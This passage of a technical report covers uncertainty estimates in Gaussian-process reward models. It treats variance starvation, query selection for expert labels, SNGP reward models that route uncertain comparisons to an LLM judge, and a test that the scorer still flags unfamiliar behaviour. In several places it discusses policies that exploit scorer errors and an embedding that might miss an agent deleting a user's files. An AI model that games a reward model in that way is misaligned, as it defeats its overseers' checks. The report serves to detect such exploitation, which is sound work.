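| Far, random features | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the model gives the lowest possible reward to an episode the expert has already scored highly. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish it from the worst episode in the pool, and if this happens to most good episodes, the algorithm has nothing left to learn from. The high query weight also sends the episode back to the expert, and would keep doing so however often the expert scored it, as with episode C earlier.

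The last row is more dangerous. Its mean of 0.3 arises by chance from the random cosine features. With the typical far mean of 0.11 for this model, about 30 of every 10,000 far episodes would have a mean above 0.3. The correct variance would reduce all their labels to zero, but the starved variance leaves this one with a label of 0.27. A policy has no reason to pursue that reward if its ordinary episodes have labels around 0.5, but it does early in training, when they may be around 0.1. The expert is also unlikely to find the mistake, because the query weight is about 90 times too low.

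A larger multiplier would not help, because the penalty lowers the labels of scored and far behavior by about the same amount. In the same model, the average variance at the labeled steps is also about 0.001 (2,000 directions determined by the data, times a noise variance of 0.1, divided by 200,000 labels). The penalty can separate the two only if the model keeps a high variance at far episodes.

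Dropping uncertain episodes depends on the variance in the same way. If the user drops every episode whose variance is more than half the signal variance, they discard the familiar episode under the VFE model and keep the far one under the random-feature model. Dropping an episode also loses its record of which actions led where, which a zero label would keep.

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter of this kind for preference labels. It trains a reward model on a few human comparisons between pairs of behavior, generates many new pairs with a learned model of the environment, and labels the better one in each pair with the reward model. It uses a generated pair for training only when an ensemble of reward models is confident and its members agree. This is a sensible protection against noisy labels, but models trained on the same few comparisons can agree on a wrong label.

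Adding a Gaussian process's own predictions to its data as if they were expert labels makes its variance too small. For an episode far from the labeled ones, the variance falls from 1 to 0.09, although nobody has watched the episode. The mean barely changes, because the added label is the model's own prediction. Generated labels should go into the policy's training data, never the scorer's.

### Choosing what the expert scores next

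The simplest way to spend the expert's time is to query the episodes with the highest variance. Zhang and colleagues show why this can waste most of it. They consider a fixed record of steps without rewards, from which the program chooses a small number for labeling. It then labels the rest with Provable Data Sharing and trains a policy offline. Under the linear assumptions, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the return of that policy falls short of the best policy's by at most

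$$\Gamma+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{x\sim d^*}\big[\sigma(x)^2\big]}.$$

The term $\Gamma$ depends on the recorded steps, not on which of them have labels. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. The distribution $d^*$ describes the steps that the best policy under the true reward would visit.

The proof splits the shortfall into three parts. The pessimistic labels underrate the best policy by at most $2\alpha\sigma(x)$ at each step it visits, which gives the second term. The offline algorithm falls short of the best policy for those labels by at most $\Gamma$. The third part, the learned policy's return under the labels minus its true return, is never positive because no label exceeds the true reward. The bound doesn't depend on uncertainty in places the best policy never visits, so expert scores there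 don't improve it. If variance starvation makes $\sigma(x)$ too small, labels can exceed the true rewards. The third part can then be positive, and the bound no longer limits how much the policy exploits the overestimates.

Nobody knows $d^*$ in advance, so the method, called SURE, estimates where good policies go. In each round it trains a policy on the current labels and picks the steps with the highest estimated long-run value as targets. It then measures how closely the features the policy would go on to visit from each unlabeled step match those of the targets. Normalizing these scores gives a reachability weight, and SURE mixes in 10 percent of the ordinary distribution of the data in case the early estimates are wrong. In Gaussian process notation, with $\rho(x)$ for the mixed weight, the score is

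$$\rho(x)\,\frac{s^2(x)}{s^2(x)+\sigma_n^2}.$$

The second factor is the query weight in the table above. In the continuous-control experiments, the program began with 64 random labels and then queried the 64 highest-scoring steps in each round.

The table shows the share of states that needed labels before the policy reached 95 percent of the return it would have had with every reward known. In Maze2d, the agent pushes a simulated ball through a maze, and in HalfCheetah, it controls a simulated running robot. Each number is an average over 50 runs.

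| Task | Steps in the record | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2d-Medium | 2 million | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Maze2d-Large | 4 million | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 200,000 | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

Querying by uncertainty alone was hardly better than random selection in the mazes, where most of the unfamiliar areas lie off the route to the goal. It helped more on HalfCheetah, which has no such route. The strongest competitor on Maze2d-Large, a method that chooses labels to best distinguish the returns of promising policies, needed 0.64 percent. SURE's advantage depends on how good a policy the user wants. To reach 80 percent of the full return on HalfCheetah, SURE needed 0.30 percent, uncertainty alone 0.31 and random selection 0.36.

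SURE also used more computation, about 20 times as much as random selection on Maze2d-Large, but it reached 90 percent of the full return with about 30 times fewer labels. The extra computation is well worth it when a human expert needs ten minutes for each score.

These results differ from the running case in several ways. The shares amount to roughly 6,000 step labels on Maze2d-Large and 1,400 on HalfCheetah, and the labels were the benchmark's own rewards, not an expert's judgment of whole episodes. The uncertainty came from a linear model on learned features, not from a sparse Gaussian process. Like a random-feature model, it becomes certain everywhere once the labels have determined its $d$ weights, which is justified only if the reward is linear in the features. The experiments measure the final policy's return and don't test the variance where the record has no data.

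A user with a few hundred episode scores can avoid part of SURE's approximation. The score stands in for the exact drop in average variance over a reference set of episodes that scoring episode $x$ would bring. Writing $c(x',x)$ for the covariance between the rewards of $x'$ and $x$ given the labels so far, this is

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{x'}\big[c(x',x)^2\big]}{s^2(x)+\sigma_n^2}.$$

For the near-copies P and Q from the earlier example, the formula gives a variance drop of $0.99^2/1.1=0.89$ at Q when the expert scores P. With 200 labels and a reference set of 1,000 episodes, computing the exact quantity for all 100,000 candidates takes about 0.05 seconds on the assumed machine. The agent's latest 1,000 episodes are a natural reference set, since their rewards affect its next update. Zhang and colleagues compared the exact quantity with SURE's shortcut in small artificial problems that satisfy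 the linear assumptions. Both methods needed 12 labels out of 4,096 to reach 95 percent of the full return, while random selection needed 36 in one problem and 132 in the other.

Taking the 64 highest scores at once can fill a batch with near-copies like P and Q. Since the variances don't depend on the expert's scores, a program can avoid this by picking one episode, updating the variances as if the expert had already scored it, then picking the next.

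No query rule can make up for behavior missing from the pool. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires the recorded episodes to cover every feature direction the best policy uses, and they note that no choice of labels can recover a missing direction. The agent first has to produce episodes with the missing behavior, and the expert will see them only if the scorer gives them a high variance.

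## An experiment with a random-feature reward model for language-model responses

In *Active Reward Learning*, the variance rose when a robot's thumb broke, but that model was an exact Gaussian process with a few force features. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) put a random-feature Gaussian process on top of a language model and tested whether it gives high uncertainty to responses it is likely to misjudge. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model fitted to people's preferences is used to train a language model. Such reward models are fast but often wrong on unfamiliar text. A large language model that reasons first is a better judge but takes far longer, so they used it as the expert and sent it only the most uncertain comparisons.

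### SNGP

The method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives the full account. A neural network turns each input into an embedding $h$, and a Gaussian process layer predicts from $h$.

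A kernel on embeddings can distinguish an unfamiliar input from the training inputs only if their embeddings differ. Training can remove this difference, because the network can discard any information that does not help predict the labels. Two very different inputs can then have nearly the same embedding, a failure known as feature collapse.

Spectral normalization limits the collapse. Many networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times as much as the input does, with $\alpha$ below 1, one block cannot shrink the distance between two inputs to less than $1-\alpha$ times its original value. To keep $\alpha$ small, the method estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a bound $c$.

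The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 32 blocks, it allows distances to shrink by a factor of four billion. Liu, Padhy and colleagues aim only to preserve distances approximately, since a strict bound makes the network less accurate. For one image classifier they set $c = 6$, where the guarantee does not apply.

The output layer uses the random cosine features $\varphi(h)$ described earlier, with fixed frequencies and trainable weights $\beta$. The raw prediction is $g = \varphi(h)^\top\beta$, and gradient descent trains $\beta$ together with the rest of the network. For yes-or-no labels, one more pass over the training data then accumulates the inverse covariance of $\beta$:

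$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top.$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$, and $\tau$ is the prior precision of each weight. The formula gives each label the same influence as a numerical score with noise variance $1/(p_i(1-p_i))$, which is at least 4. A comparison that the model predicts with 90 percent confidence counts like a score with noise variance of about 11, so easy comparisons lower the posterior variance very little.

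In the version that Xu and colleagues use, the uncertainty $u$ and the final prediction are

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\varphi(h)^\top\Sigma\,\varphi(h)}, \qquad \text{prediction} = \frac{g}{u}.$$

The term multiplied by $\lambda$ is the predictive variance. A value of $g = 2$ corresponds to an 88 percent chance that the first response is better. That chance falls to 82 percent with $u = 1.3$ and to 50.5 percent with $u = 100$. SNGP moves an unfamiliar comparison toward a tie, whereas a pessimistic label lowers the reward of unfamiliar behavior.

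Liu, Padhy and colleagues tested whether this helps detect unfamiliar text. They trained BERT, an older language model, to sort requests among 150 services, then added 1,500 out-of-scope requests, which belonged to none of them. The detection score below is the chance that the model is less confident about a random out-of-scope request than about a random in-scope one.

| Model | Detection score |
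|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.897 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.964 |

SNGP needs only one network, compared with ten for the ensemble. Spectral normalization does not always help. In a test of detecting photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar to a classifier of everyday objects, the detection score was 0.964 without normalization and 0.960 with it.

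### Why the model compares pairs

Xu and colleagues feed the network a prompt and two responses together, and the output estimates the difference between the two rewards. They do this because, in the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of these probabilities, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine the reward of a single response. If several reward models give a response different rewards, the models may differ only in their offsets. The uncertainty of a comparison has a clear meaning because a comparison is an ordinary yes-or-no prediction.

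This is a good reason not to use the variance of a single response's reward, but it does not rule out a Gaussian process over single responses. Such a model can calculate the variance of the difference between two rewards, where a shared offset cancels, as with the near-copies P and Q. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, instead sets its bounds on a preference from the ends of two separate reward intervals, so uncertainty about a shared offset widens the bounds.

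Pairs are enough for training a language model. The policy gradient methods in the paper generate $K$ responses to each prompt and reward each response by its average advantage over the others:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big).$$

With four responses, that takes six comparisons per prompt. A pool of 100,000 episodes has about five billion pairs, too many for a pairwise model to compare them all. A pairwise model would also be unnecessary when an expert gives numerical scores, since ratings of single responses make the uncertainty well defined, as Xu and colleagues note. They chose pairs because preference data are more plentiful than high-quality ratings.

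### Whether high uncertainty marks mistakes

Xu and colleagues trained the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,766 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. They included each pair in both orders so that the model would not favor a response because of its position. After two passes over the data, they froze the weights and used a third pass to compute the covariance.

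They tested the model on two outside benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench has 11,943 pairs that are hard for reward models because style often points to the wrong answer. The Gaussian process layer reduced accuracy only slightly. An ordinary output layer ranked 80.1 percent of held-out HelpSteer2 pairs correctly, and SNGP ranked 79.3 percent correctly. On RewardBench the results were 87.7 and 87.3 percent, and on RM-Bench they were 68.7 and 68.0 percent.

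Average uncertainty was higher on both outside benchmarks than on HelpSteer2. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, but the relationship was weak. Xu and colleagues report correlations of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench on their conference poster.

The routing test measures how useful such a weak signal is. Xu and colleagues sent pairs whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model much more accurate than the reward model. They compared this with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

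| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
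| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2 percent of pairs to the judge brought 38 percent of the improvement from sending them all. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1 percent brought 69 percent. Sending pairs at random should on average bring a share of the improvement equal to the share of pairs sent, so the judge does help more on the uncertain pairs.

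Random routing is a weak baseline, however. Xu and colleagues did not test sending the judge the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to a tie, which an ordinary reward model can identify without a Gaussian process. They argue that near-ties mostly reflect real disagreement among people, which a judge cannot resolve, and that the variance reflects missing training data, which a judge can make up for. This argument is reasonable, but the experiment does not test it.

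The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. With 9.2 percent of the pairs routed to the judge, scoring RewardBench took 245 seconds when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 208 when they were chosen at random. At 24.1 percent, the times were 540 and 361 seconds. Uncertainty routing still gave more accuracy for the same time, reaching 89.2 percent in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1. In a budget of expert hours, hard episodes would probably also take longer than the average ten minutes.

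### Training a policy with the routed rewards

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself on 19,456 prompts, with four responses to each. They compared the trained models on three benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often the model beats a fixed opponent, and the AlpacaEval column is corrected for answer length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

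| Rewards during training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | none | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs to the judge | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs to the judge | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

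Uncertainty routing beat random routing in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two percentage points in each direction, so the interval for the best policy overlaps the one for the reward model alone. Two of the three random-routing policies did worse on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without a judge, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. This suggests that much of the variation is noise.

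The policy also stayed close to the labeled data. With a threshold of 1.35, about a quarter of the benchmark pairs went to the judge, but only 6.6 percent of the pairs produced during training did. The policy started from the same model as the reward model and trained for one pass over the prompts. The experiment did not test whether the uncertainty would rise if a policy found a strange way to earn reward.

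### How far the benchmarks were from the labels

According to the paper's appendix, the output layer had 4,096 random features, fewer than the 6,766 training pairs, which become 13,532 inputs when each pair appears in both orders. Variance starvation was therefore a real possibility. The study reports the uncertainty directly, so the published settings of $\tau = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 10$ allow a rough check. The arithmetic below is this report's own and assumes that the software matches the published formulas.

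Before any labels, the predictive variance is $1/\tau = 1{,}000$ and the uncertainty $u$ is 100. Each training input adds at most 0.25 to the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}$, so all the inputs add at most 3,383, or an average of 0.83 for each of the 4,096 directions. A far pair, whose features are spread evenly over those directions, has an average variance of at least 1.2 and an uncertainty of about 3.6. This holds even if the labels have constrained every direction and left only about a thousandth of the prior variance. If the labels constrain only some directions, the uncertainty is much higher.

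Xu and colleagues used uncertainty thresholds from 1.20 to 1.45. An uncertainty of 1.45 corresponds to a variance of 0.11, and only about 2 percent of the pairs in either benchmark exceeded it. None had an uncertainty above 10. Nearly all the pairs were therefore much closer to the training data, as the network represents it, than a far pair would be. The experiment ranked moderately unfamiliar pairs and did not test pairs far from every label.

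It is unclear why the model's variance was so low on the benchmark pairs. They may resemble the training pairs, since both consist of prompts with chat responses. The network may also have mapped different kinds of text to similar embeddings, which is plausible because Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalization only to the linear layer in the last block. The variance was below 0.11 on nearly every RM-Bench pair, but the model ranked only 68 percent of them correctly.

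The narrow range also means that small changes in the threshold have large effects. Lowering it from 1.45 to 1.30 raises the share of RewardBench pairs sent to the judge from 1.9 to 42.5 percent. A threshold copied from one model to another could easily overwhelm the expert or send almost nothing.

### What a scorer with few labels can take from it

Xu and colleagues did not compare the random-feature layer with an exact Gaussian process on the same embeddings, so we can't distinguish the effects of any variance starvation from those of feature collapse. The comparison would have been easy with 13,532 inputs, even though yes-or-no labels require factorizing the kernel matrix several times.

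The training labels also shaped the network that produces the embeddings, but the covariance is computed as if those embeddings were fixed, so the variance doesn't reflect how the network would differ if the labels had been different. Liu, Padhy and colleagues recommend ensembles of SNGP models partly for this reason, and on the out-of-scope requests an ensemble raised the detection score from 0.969 to 0.973.

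The running case has 200 scored episodes, far fewer than the 6,766 pairs. With 200 labels and 4,096 features, an episode far from the scored ones would keep at least 95 percent of its prior variance on average, so variance starvation would be a minor concern. But 200 labels are probably too few to train eight billion parameters, so the user would more likely keep a pretrained network fixed and fit only the output layer. In that case, the exact Gaussian process is the better choice.

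A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no other test of a sparse or random-feature Gaussian process on rewards under distribution shift. Three papers come close:

- *RewardUQ* compares ensembles with Bayesian methods that approximate the uncertainty of a single reward model's weights. The size of the language model and its initialization affected performance most, and starting from a model already tuned for reward prediction helped. The choice of embedding may therefore matter more to a scorer than the choice of approximation.
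- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) includes a variational Bayesian last layer among its baselines, a close relative of SNGP's output layer. It measures accuracy on the half of the test examples with the lowest uncertainty, and those examples come from the same datasets as the training data.
- *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits an SVGP to the long-run value of states and uses its uncertainty to choose where to collect data. Its model does not predict rewards, and errors in long-run values also depend on the policy and on later steps.

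## Choosing a method and testing whether it still warns

The choice of method depends on the number of labels, whether they are numerical scores, and whether the user needs rewards for individual episodes or joint statements about the pool. The computing times below are for the running example on the machine assumed earlier.

| Labels and question | Method | Computation | Variance at a far episode | Main failure |
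|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores, up to about 20,000 | Exact Gaussian process | Three seconds per factorization at 20,000 labels, far less at 200 | Signal variance | Wrong length scale or features |
| Pass-or-fail marks or comparisons of a few hundred episodes | SVGP with an inducing point at every labeled episode | Seconds | Signal variance | Training stopped too early |
| A score on every step | VFE or SVGP with about 1,000 inducing points | 0.2 seconds per evaluation, two minutes for the pool | Signal variance | High variance at scored steps with no inducing point nearby |
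| Episode totals, or labels that keep arriving | Random features, with $D$ at least ten times the effective dimension | About a minute for the pool's totals | On average, a share $1-d_{\text{eff}}/D$ of the signal variance | Variance starvation |
| Averages, rankings or batches over the pool | Decoupled samples from an exact or inducing-point model | 0.3 seconds for a thousand draws | Full prior spread | Inherits the underlying model's errors |

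Most scorers that rely on an expert's own ratings can use the exact model. With more labels, another option is to discard some and keep the exact formulas. Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BO-Arena*, on Bayesian optimization problems with about 20,000 evaluations. They fitted an exact Gaussian process to only the last 100 observations. This approach was competitive with EULBO, which uses a sparse variational Gaussian process, and often needed far fewer iterations.

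That experiment measured the best value found, not the variance, and an optimizer mainly needs accuracy near its current best point. A scorer has to rate the whole pool, so it should keep labels from every kind of behavior instead of the latest ones. Taking every fortieth step of the 200 scored episodes leaves 5,000 labels, and computing exact variances for all hundred million steps in the pool then takes about 45 minutes. With fixed kernel settings, removing labels cannot lower the variance. The smaller model may therefore flag some familiar steps for the expert, but it will still flag every step far from the labels that the full model would have flagged.

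### An acceptance test

The thresholds in the four-step test below are this report's own suggestions, not published standards. Users should tighten them if a missed warning would do serious harm.

The user first needs a variance above which an episode counts as unfamiliar. A fixed fraction of the signal variance works badly when there are many features, for reasons given below. A better reference is the variance each scored episode would have if the expert had not scored it. For an exact model with $A = K + \sigma_n^2 I$, this leave-one-out variance is

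$$s^2_{-i} = \frac{1}{[A^{-1}]_{ii}} - \sigma_n^2.$$

The model then flags an unlabeled episode if its variance exceeds the 95th percentile of these values. About 5 percent of the unscored episodes that resemble the scored ones will exceed it. The percentile should come from scored episodes picked at random, because episodes picked for their high variance would raise it. With step labels, the calculation has to leave out whole episodes, since neighboring steps would otherwise give almost every step a low variance.

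### Step 1: Compare with exact variances

You can check the approximation by computing exact variances for 1,000 randomly drawn unlabeled episodes, using the same kernel settings as the approximate model. With 20,000 labels this takes under four seconds. You can then calculate the ratio of approximate to exact variance and compare the two sets of flagged episodes.

A reasonable standard is that the ratio falls between 0.5 and 2 for 95 percent of the sample and the approximate model flags every episode that the exact model flags. The sample is too small if the exact model flags fewer than 60 episodes, because it takes about 60 flags with no misses to show with 95 percent confidence that the true miss rate is below 5 percent. The smallest ratios should be checked separately, because an average over the sample would hide a few far episodes to which the approximate model gives almost no variance.

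The comparison should then be repeated with the exact model using kernel settings it fitted itself, on 2,000 labels if there are too many to use all. If the two models agree under shared settings but disagree when the exact model uses its own, the approximation has distorted the settings, as in the noise biases that Bauer and colleagues found.

With 200,000 labels, the exact factorization is impractical. There are three substitutes, each with a limitation:

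- An exact model on 20,000 randomly chosen labels gives an upper limit on the full exact variance. It can prove that an approximate variance is too high, but not that one is too low.
- An iterative solver can use all the labels. Lin points out that such solvers work in the exact model up to a numerical tolerance, whereas other scalable methods often replace the model. For each test episode, conjugate gradients solves $Av = k_*$, and the variance is $k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top v$. Starting from $v=0$, this estimate falls toward the exact value from above. A hundred iterations for 200 test episodes take about 33 minutes. The solver should run until the estimates stop changing.
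- Fitting both models to the same 20,000 labels reveals errors in either direction. However, variance starvation gets worse as labels accumulate, so a random-feature model that passes at 20,000 labels may fail at 200,000.

### Step 2: Probe with behavior nobody has scored

The next step is to produce episodes that are certain to be unlike the scored ones. A robot can grasp at empty air or drop the box on purpose, and a software agent can take random actions or run a policy trained for another task. These episodes should go through the same recording and feature code as the real ones. Typing an absurd value into a feature vector tests only the kernel formula, and a squared exponential kernel will nearly always pass that test.

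Each probe should keep at least 90 percent of the signal variance, or of its own prior variance for episode totals. A probe that exceeds the flagging threshold but keeps less than 90 percent is a partial pass, because the lower variance implies that the model has information about behavior nobody has scored. This is acceptable only if step 3 shows that the model's predictions hold up on unfamiliar policies.

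If a probe fails but its exact variance is high, the approximation caused the failure. If the exact variance is also low, comparing the probe's features with those of the scored episode that has the highest kernel value with it shows the cause. If the features differ clearly, the length scale is too long. If they are nearly the same, the features do not capture the change in behavior.

### Step 3: Hold out a whole policy

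A random held-out set cannot show what happens when the policy changes. If the 200 scores come from five stages of training, with 40 episodes each, you can test this by removing all 40 episodes of the last stage and predicting their scores. Before predicting, you need to refit everything the labels influenced, including the kernel settings, the inducing points and any fine-tuned embedding. You can then compare the result with that of a model that lost 40 random episodes instead.

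Both the variance and the error should be larger for the missing stage. The statistic $r^\top V^{-1} r$ tests whether the variance rises enough, where $r$ is the vector of 40 prediction errors and $V$ is the posterior covariance matrix of the 40 rewards plus $\sigma_n^2 I$. If the model is right, the statistic averages 40 and exceeds 56 only one time in 20. The test uses the full matrix because a new policy's errors tend to share a cause.

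Repeating this for each stage takes almost no computation and gives five examples of a changed policy instead of one. Comparing whole stages is more informative than correlating variance with error across single episodes, because even a correct variance predicts individual errors poorly. In the language-model experiment, the correlations between uncertainty and accuracy were only about −0.2.

### Step 4: Repeat after each round of policy training

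Training changes the policy, and each round of labels can change the kernel settings, so a method that passed the tests earlier may fail them now. It should be tested again after each round by running step 1 on the newest episodes, rerunning the same probes, and holding out the newest scored stage.

The expert should also score ten episodes chosen at random from those the model did not flag in the newest round, which takes 100 minutes. Otherwise the expert would never see episodes on which the model is wrongly confident. If the model is calibrated, $r^\top V^{-1} r$ for the ten episodes averages 10 and exceeds 18 one time in 20.

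| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: variance far below exact at unfamiliar episodes | Formula without the prior variance, or starved random features | Switch to inducing points with the full variance formula, or add features |
| Step 1: variance far above exact at scored behavior | No inducing point nearby, or unfinished training | Add scored episodes as inducing points, or train longer |
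| Step 1: agreement only under shared settings | Biased noise variance or length scale | Fix the noise from repeated scores and start training from the exact model's settings |
| Step 2: exact variance low, features differ | Length scale too long | Cap it, or use a shorter plausible value for the variance |
| Step 2: exact variance low, features alike | Features miss the change | Add features or change the embedding |
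| Step 3: error rises, variance does not | Long length scale, small signal variance or missing features | Fix the cause before training on the predicted rewards |
| Step 3: variance rises, error does not | Length scale too short, or an irrelevant feature | Often acceptable; lengthen the scale if the expert receives too many queries |
| Step 3: neither rises | The missing stage resembles the others | Hold out a more unusual policy |
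| Step 4: predicted rewards climb, expert scores do not | The policy exploits an error in the scorer | Stop training, score the newest episodes and refit |

### Length scales fitted to few labels

Step 1 can show only that an approximation reproduces the exact model. If the exact model is overconfident, a perfect approximation will be too.

A few labels often cannot determine the length scale. Suppose the expert has given two episodes a score of 0.5 each, and the model has a prior mean of 0, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The marginal likelihood then keeps rising as the length scale grows, and an infinite length scale makes the two scores 2.7 times as likely as a very short one. With an infinite length scale, every episode in the pool has a posterior variance of about 0.05. The usual fitting procedure, which maximizes the marginal likelihood, would therefore leave the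 model with little uncertainty about any episode's reward after only two scores.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, measured this kind of overconfidence by counting the test points that fell more than 1.41 standard deviations from the prediction. About 16 percent of points should fall that far away if the model is right. On a robot-arm data set with 21 features, the rate was 98 percent for an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to 850 labels and 97 percent with 10,000 labels. Averaging over many plausible kernel settings lowered it only to 76 percent with 850 labels. As printed, their formula compares noisy outcomes with the uncertainty about the noiseless function, which inflates all these rates. The test points were also random draws from the same data, so the model could be more overconfident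 on episodes from a changed policy.

Their remedy is to compute a range of kernel settings that contains the true settings with 95 percent probability. The mean still comes from the ordinary fit, but the variance comes from the shortest length scales in the range. This lowered the rate on the robot-arm data to 8 percent with 850 labels and 1 percent with 10,000. Their theorem also multiplies the standard deviation by a factor $\gamma$, where $\gamma^2$ is the product over features of the ratio of the longest length scale to the shortest. With ten features and a ratio of 2 for each, $\gamma$ is 32, which would make every error bar too wide to be useful. Capone and colleagues left this factor out of their experiments because the squared exponential kernel didn't seem to need it in their tests, so the theorem does not cover the reported rates.

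A simple version for a kernel with one length scale is to use the shortest length scale whose log marginal likelihood is within 1.9 of the maximum. The length scales that meet this cutoff form roughly a 95 percent interval. In the example with two scores, the log marginal likelihood varies by only 0.98 between very short and infinite length scales. The labels therefore don't rule out any length scale, so the rule picks a very short one, and the variance at any unscored episode should stay near 1.

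More labels do not always solve the problem. According to *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022), very different combinations of settings can have nearly the same marginal likelihood even on large data sets, and the training objective of inducing-point methods distinguishes them no better and sometimes worse. The number of features matters too. In the experiments in *Stochastic Variational Inference for Bayesian Sparse Gaussian Process Regression* (2017), the length scales were much more uncertain on a data set with 77 features than on one with 8.

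The fitted length scale can also be too short, which wastes the expert's time, though one that is too long hides unfamiliar behavior. In *Gaussian process modelling of multiple short time series* (2012), nearly all fits to very small synthetic data sets had a short length scale, and many had almost no noise. Limiting both settings to sensible ranges improved the fits drastically. An exercise in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests starting the optimizer once from a long length scale with large noise and once from a short one with small noise. If the two fits differ, the labels don't clearly determine the length scale and noise.

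### A signal variance that is too small

Pessimistic labels depend on the signal variance being right. Step 2 cannot check this, because it compares each probe with the fitted signal variance. Suppose the expert scores from 0 to 10 but has so far scored only mediocre episodes, all close to 6, and the fitted signal standard deviation is 0.2. An episode far from the scored ones keeps all of the fitted variance and passes the probe test. With a multiplier of 1 its label is 5.8, although the expert might have given it a 1. Step 3 would catch this only if the missing stage contained unusually good or bad episodes.

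Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, describe how the estimated signal variance can shrink during a search. The best-fitting value is $\frac1n y^\top K^{-1}y$, where $K$ here has ones on its diagonal. When the search keeps choosing inputs similar to earlier ones, the model fits them easily and this value falls. Rescaling the data after each round reinforces the decline. They therefore standardize the observations and fix the signal variance at 1.

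Fixing the signal variance at 1 is not enough for the mediocre episodes, because standardizing divides the scores by their standard deviation of 0.2. The user should instead set it from the expert's scale. A quarter of the range, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, is a reasonable starting value. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) gives a general reason to use outside information, because this setting is important for the model's uncertainty but training data alone hardly determine it.

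### Features that miss the change

The exact and approximate models use the same features, so both fail if the features don't reflect what the agent did differently. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated feature collapse in Gaussian processes that use a trained network's features. Without constraints, training mapped inputs far from the training data to the features of training points.

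SNGP constrains the network to preserve distances, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint. Researchers disagree about how tight it should be. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that too strict a constraint increases collapse, because the network's outputs then cluster around their mean. Shrinking all distances equally would do no harm, since a shorter length scale undoes it. The danger is that the network shrinks the differences between familiar and unfamiliar behavior more than the differences among familiar episodes.

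With 200 scores, the network is usually pretrained and fixed, so the expert's labels cannot cause a collapse. The embedding may still miss what the expert cares about. For example, a transcript embedding might capture the subject of a task but hardly change if the agent deletes the user's files at the end. One can test this by editing a scored episode so that the expert would reverse the score, then computing the kernel value between the two versions. If that value is 0.95, the original's score leaves the edited version with a variance of at most 0.18, and the model will give both almost the same reward.

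### Many features and nearly equal distances

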